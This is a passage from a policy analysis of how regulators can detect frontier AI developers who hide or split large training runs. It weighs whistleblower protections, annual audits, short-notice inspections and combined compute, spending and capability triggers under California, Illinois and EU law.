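Spreading the work over more sites usually means that more people could report it. Suppose that five people at each site know enough to recognise an undeclared training run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The probability of at least one report from n sites is

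1 − 0.99^(5n)

That is about 5% for one site, 40% for 10 sites and 92% for 50 sites. Nobody knows whether 1% is realistic, and employees' decisions aren't independent. The number of informed people also may not grow with the number of sites, because local technicians may know only that the chips are busy, while the few people who understand the whole project work together at headquarters. Rahman's ratings favour whistleblower programmes against companies but not against states, which makes sense because a state can punish whistleblowers much more severely.

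California's SB 53 protects some of the people who would know if a developer violated it. The law prohibits retaliation against "covered employees" who report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue if the developer retaliates. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

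However, a covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include the accountant or the engineer who moves the model. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but they don't get all of SB 53's new rights. The new rights don't extend to a compute provider's staff, who may be the first to notice that two customers are working together.

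Illinois uses the same narrow definition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the state has also created confidential reporting channels. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. Erben and colleagues want protection for people at both developers and cloud companies and leave open whether the directive is enough.

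SB 53 offers no financial reward for reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In California, where the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may not compensate someone who risks a highly paid career. Under the EU's much larger maximum fines, 10% could be millions of euros. Large rewards can attract unfounded reports, so a regulator should pay only when the information leads to a penalty.

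Whistleblower programmes are inexpensive for companies that comply. Legislators could improve current programmes by protecting anyone at a developer, contractor or compute provider who reports hidden training. An employee's reasonable belief should be enough to qualify for protection, because few people at any one site can calculate the total compute.

### Audits

From January 1, 2028, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later gets 90 days before the duty begins. The auditor may see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of published documents, and the audit report must describe any significant failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to the California Assembly analysis, SB 53 originally included audits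 starting in 2030, but its sponsors removed them.

The Illinois audit could reveal a second, undeclared training run at a company that has already declared one frontier model. But it is meant to check compliance with the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and related duties, not to add up all the company's compute. And a company that hides every run above 10^26 FLOP doesn't appear to be a frontier developer, so it has no reason to hire an auditor.

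The audit would be much more useful against splitting if the auditor compared the company's cloud invoices and chip inventory with the training runs and other work it declared. With this small change, large amounts of unexplained compute would appear in the report. The same duty could apply to every company above a spending trigger, whether or not it admitted to training a frontier model.

Auditors also depend on the companies that choose and pay them. Illinois prohibits financial interests between the two and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient with a client to keep its business. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for others to check the auditor's conclusions.

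### Inspections at short notice

An inspector can count the chips at a site and ask to see what the chips are running. Inspecting at short notice leaves a developer less time to remove equipment or prepare false records. Inspections are most useful for checking a specific suspicion, such as a site that uses far more power than its declared jobs require.

Inspectors also become more likely to find a hidden project as it spreads to more sites. Suppose a regulator knows of 20 sites and inspects four at random. If the undeclared work is at one of them, the regulator has a 20% chance of visiting it. If the work is at five, the chance of visiting at least one is 72%. This calculation assumes inspectors recognise the work when they see it, and it excludes sites the regulator doesn't know about.

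A developer can stop a job remotely or move it to another site within minutes, long before an inspector can enter. Inspectors should therefore be able to preserve logs immediately and visit several linked sites at once. Such visits are expensive and intrusive, and they may expose the secrets of other customers in a shared data centre.

Current law gives regulators limited powers to do this. If documents aren't enough, the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to its source code. It doesn't expressly let the Commission make unannounced visits to data centres. SB 53 contains no inspection power, so California would have to rely on its general investigative powers. A new inspection power should require a court order or a similarly independent check, because an inspector may see trade secrets unrelated to the suspected violation.

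### Combining the triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks increase gradually, whereas a legal threshold has to separate the developers it covers from those it doesn't. It recommends a practical compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure.

A regulator can use compute as the only trigger, as a filter for choosing which models to test for dangerous capabilities, or as one of several alternative triggers. The table below applies these arrangements to five hypothetical developers, assuming a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a spending trigger of $1 billion.

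| Developer | Compute as the only trigger | Compute as a filter for capability tests | Compute, spending or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company that declares a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Tested | Covered |
| Large company that hides the same run by splitting it | Missed | Missed | Covered through its spending |
| Start-up that declares a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $200 million | Covered | Tested | Covered |
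| Small company with a very capable distilled model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Covered if the regulator notices its capabilities |
| Company that spends $1.5 billion on AI but trains only harmless models | Not covered | Not tested | Covered |

Using compute alone is the simplest arrangement, but any successful split defeats it. Compute works better as an initial filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this use and argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and can't replace one another. A filter spares developers of large but harmless models unnecessary duties, but it misses models that stay below the compute threshold, so it is just as vulnerable to splitting.

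Alternative triggers are the hardest to avoid, because a developer has to stay below all of them. But if every trigger brought the full set of duties, a company could face expensive evaluations merely because it spent a lot on harmless research (last row of the table).

The best arrangement would use alternative triggers to impose light duties and capability tests to impose heavy ones. A company would file a list of its large training runs and compute providers if it exceeded either the compute threshold or the spending trigger, or if the regulator had designated one of its models. The regulator would then choose which models to test. The company with $1.5 billion of harmless research would file a few pages of paperwork a year. The company that split its training run would have to declare the run or sign a false list, which its employees, auditors and providers could contradict.
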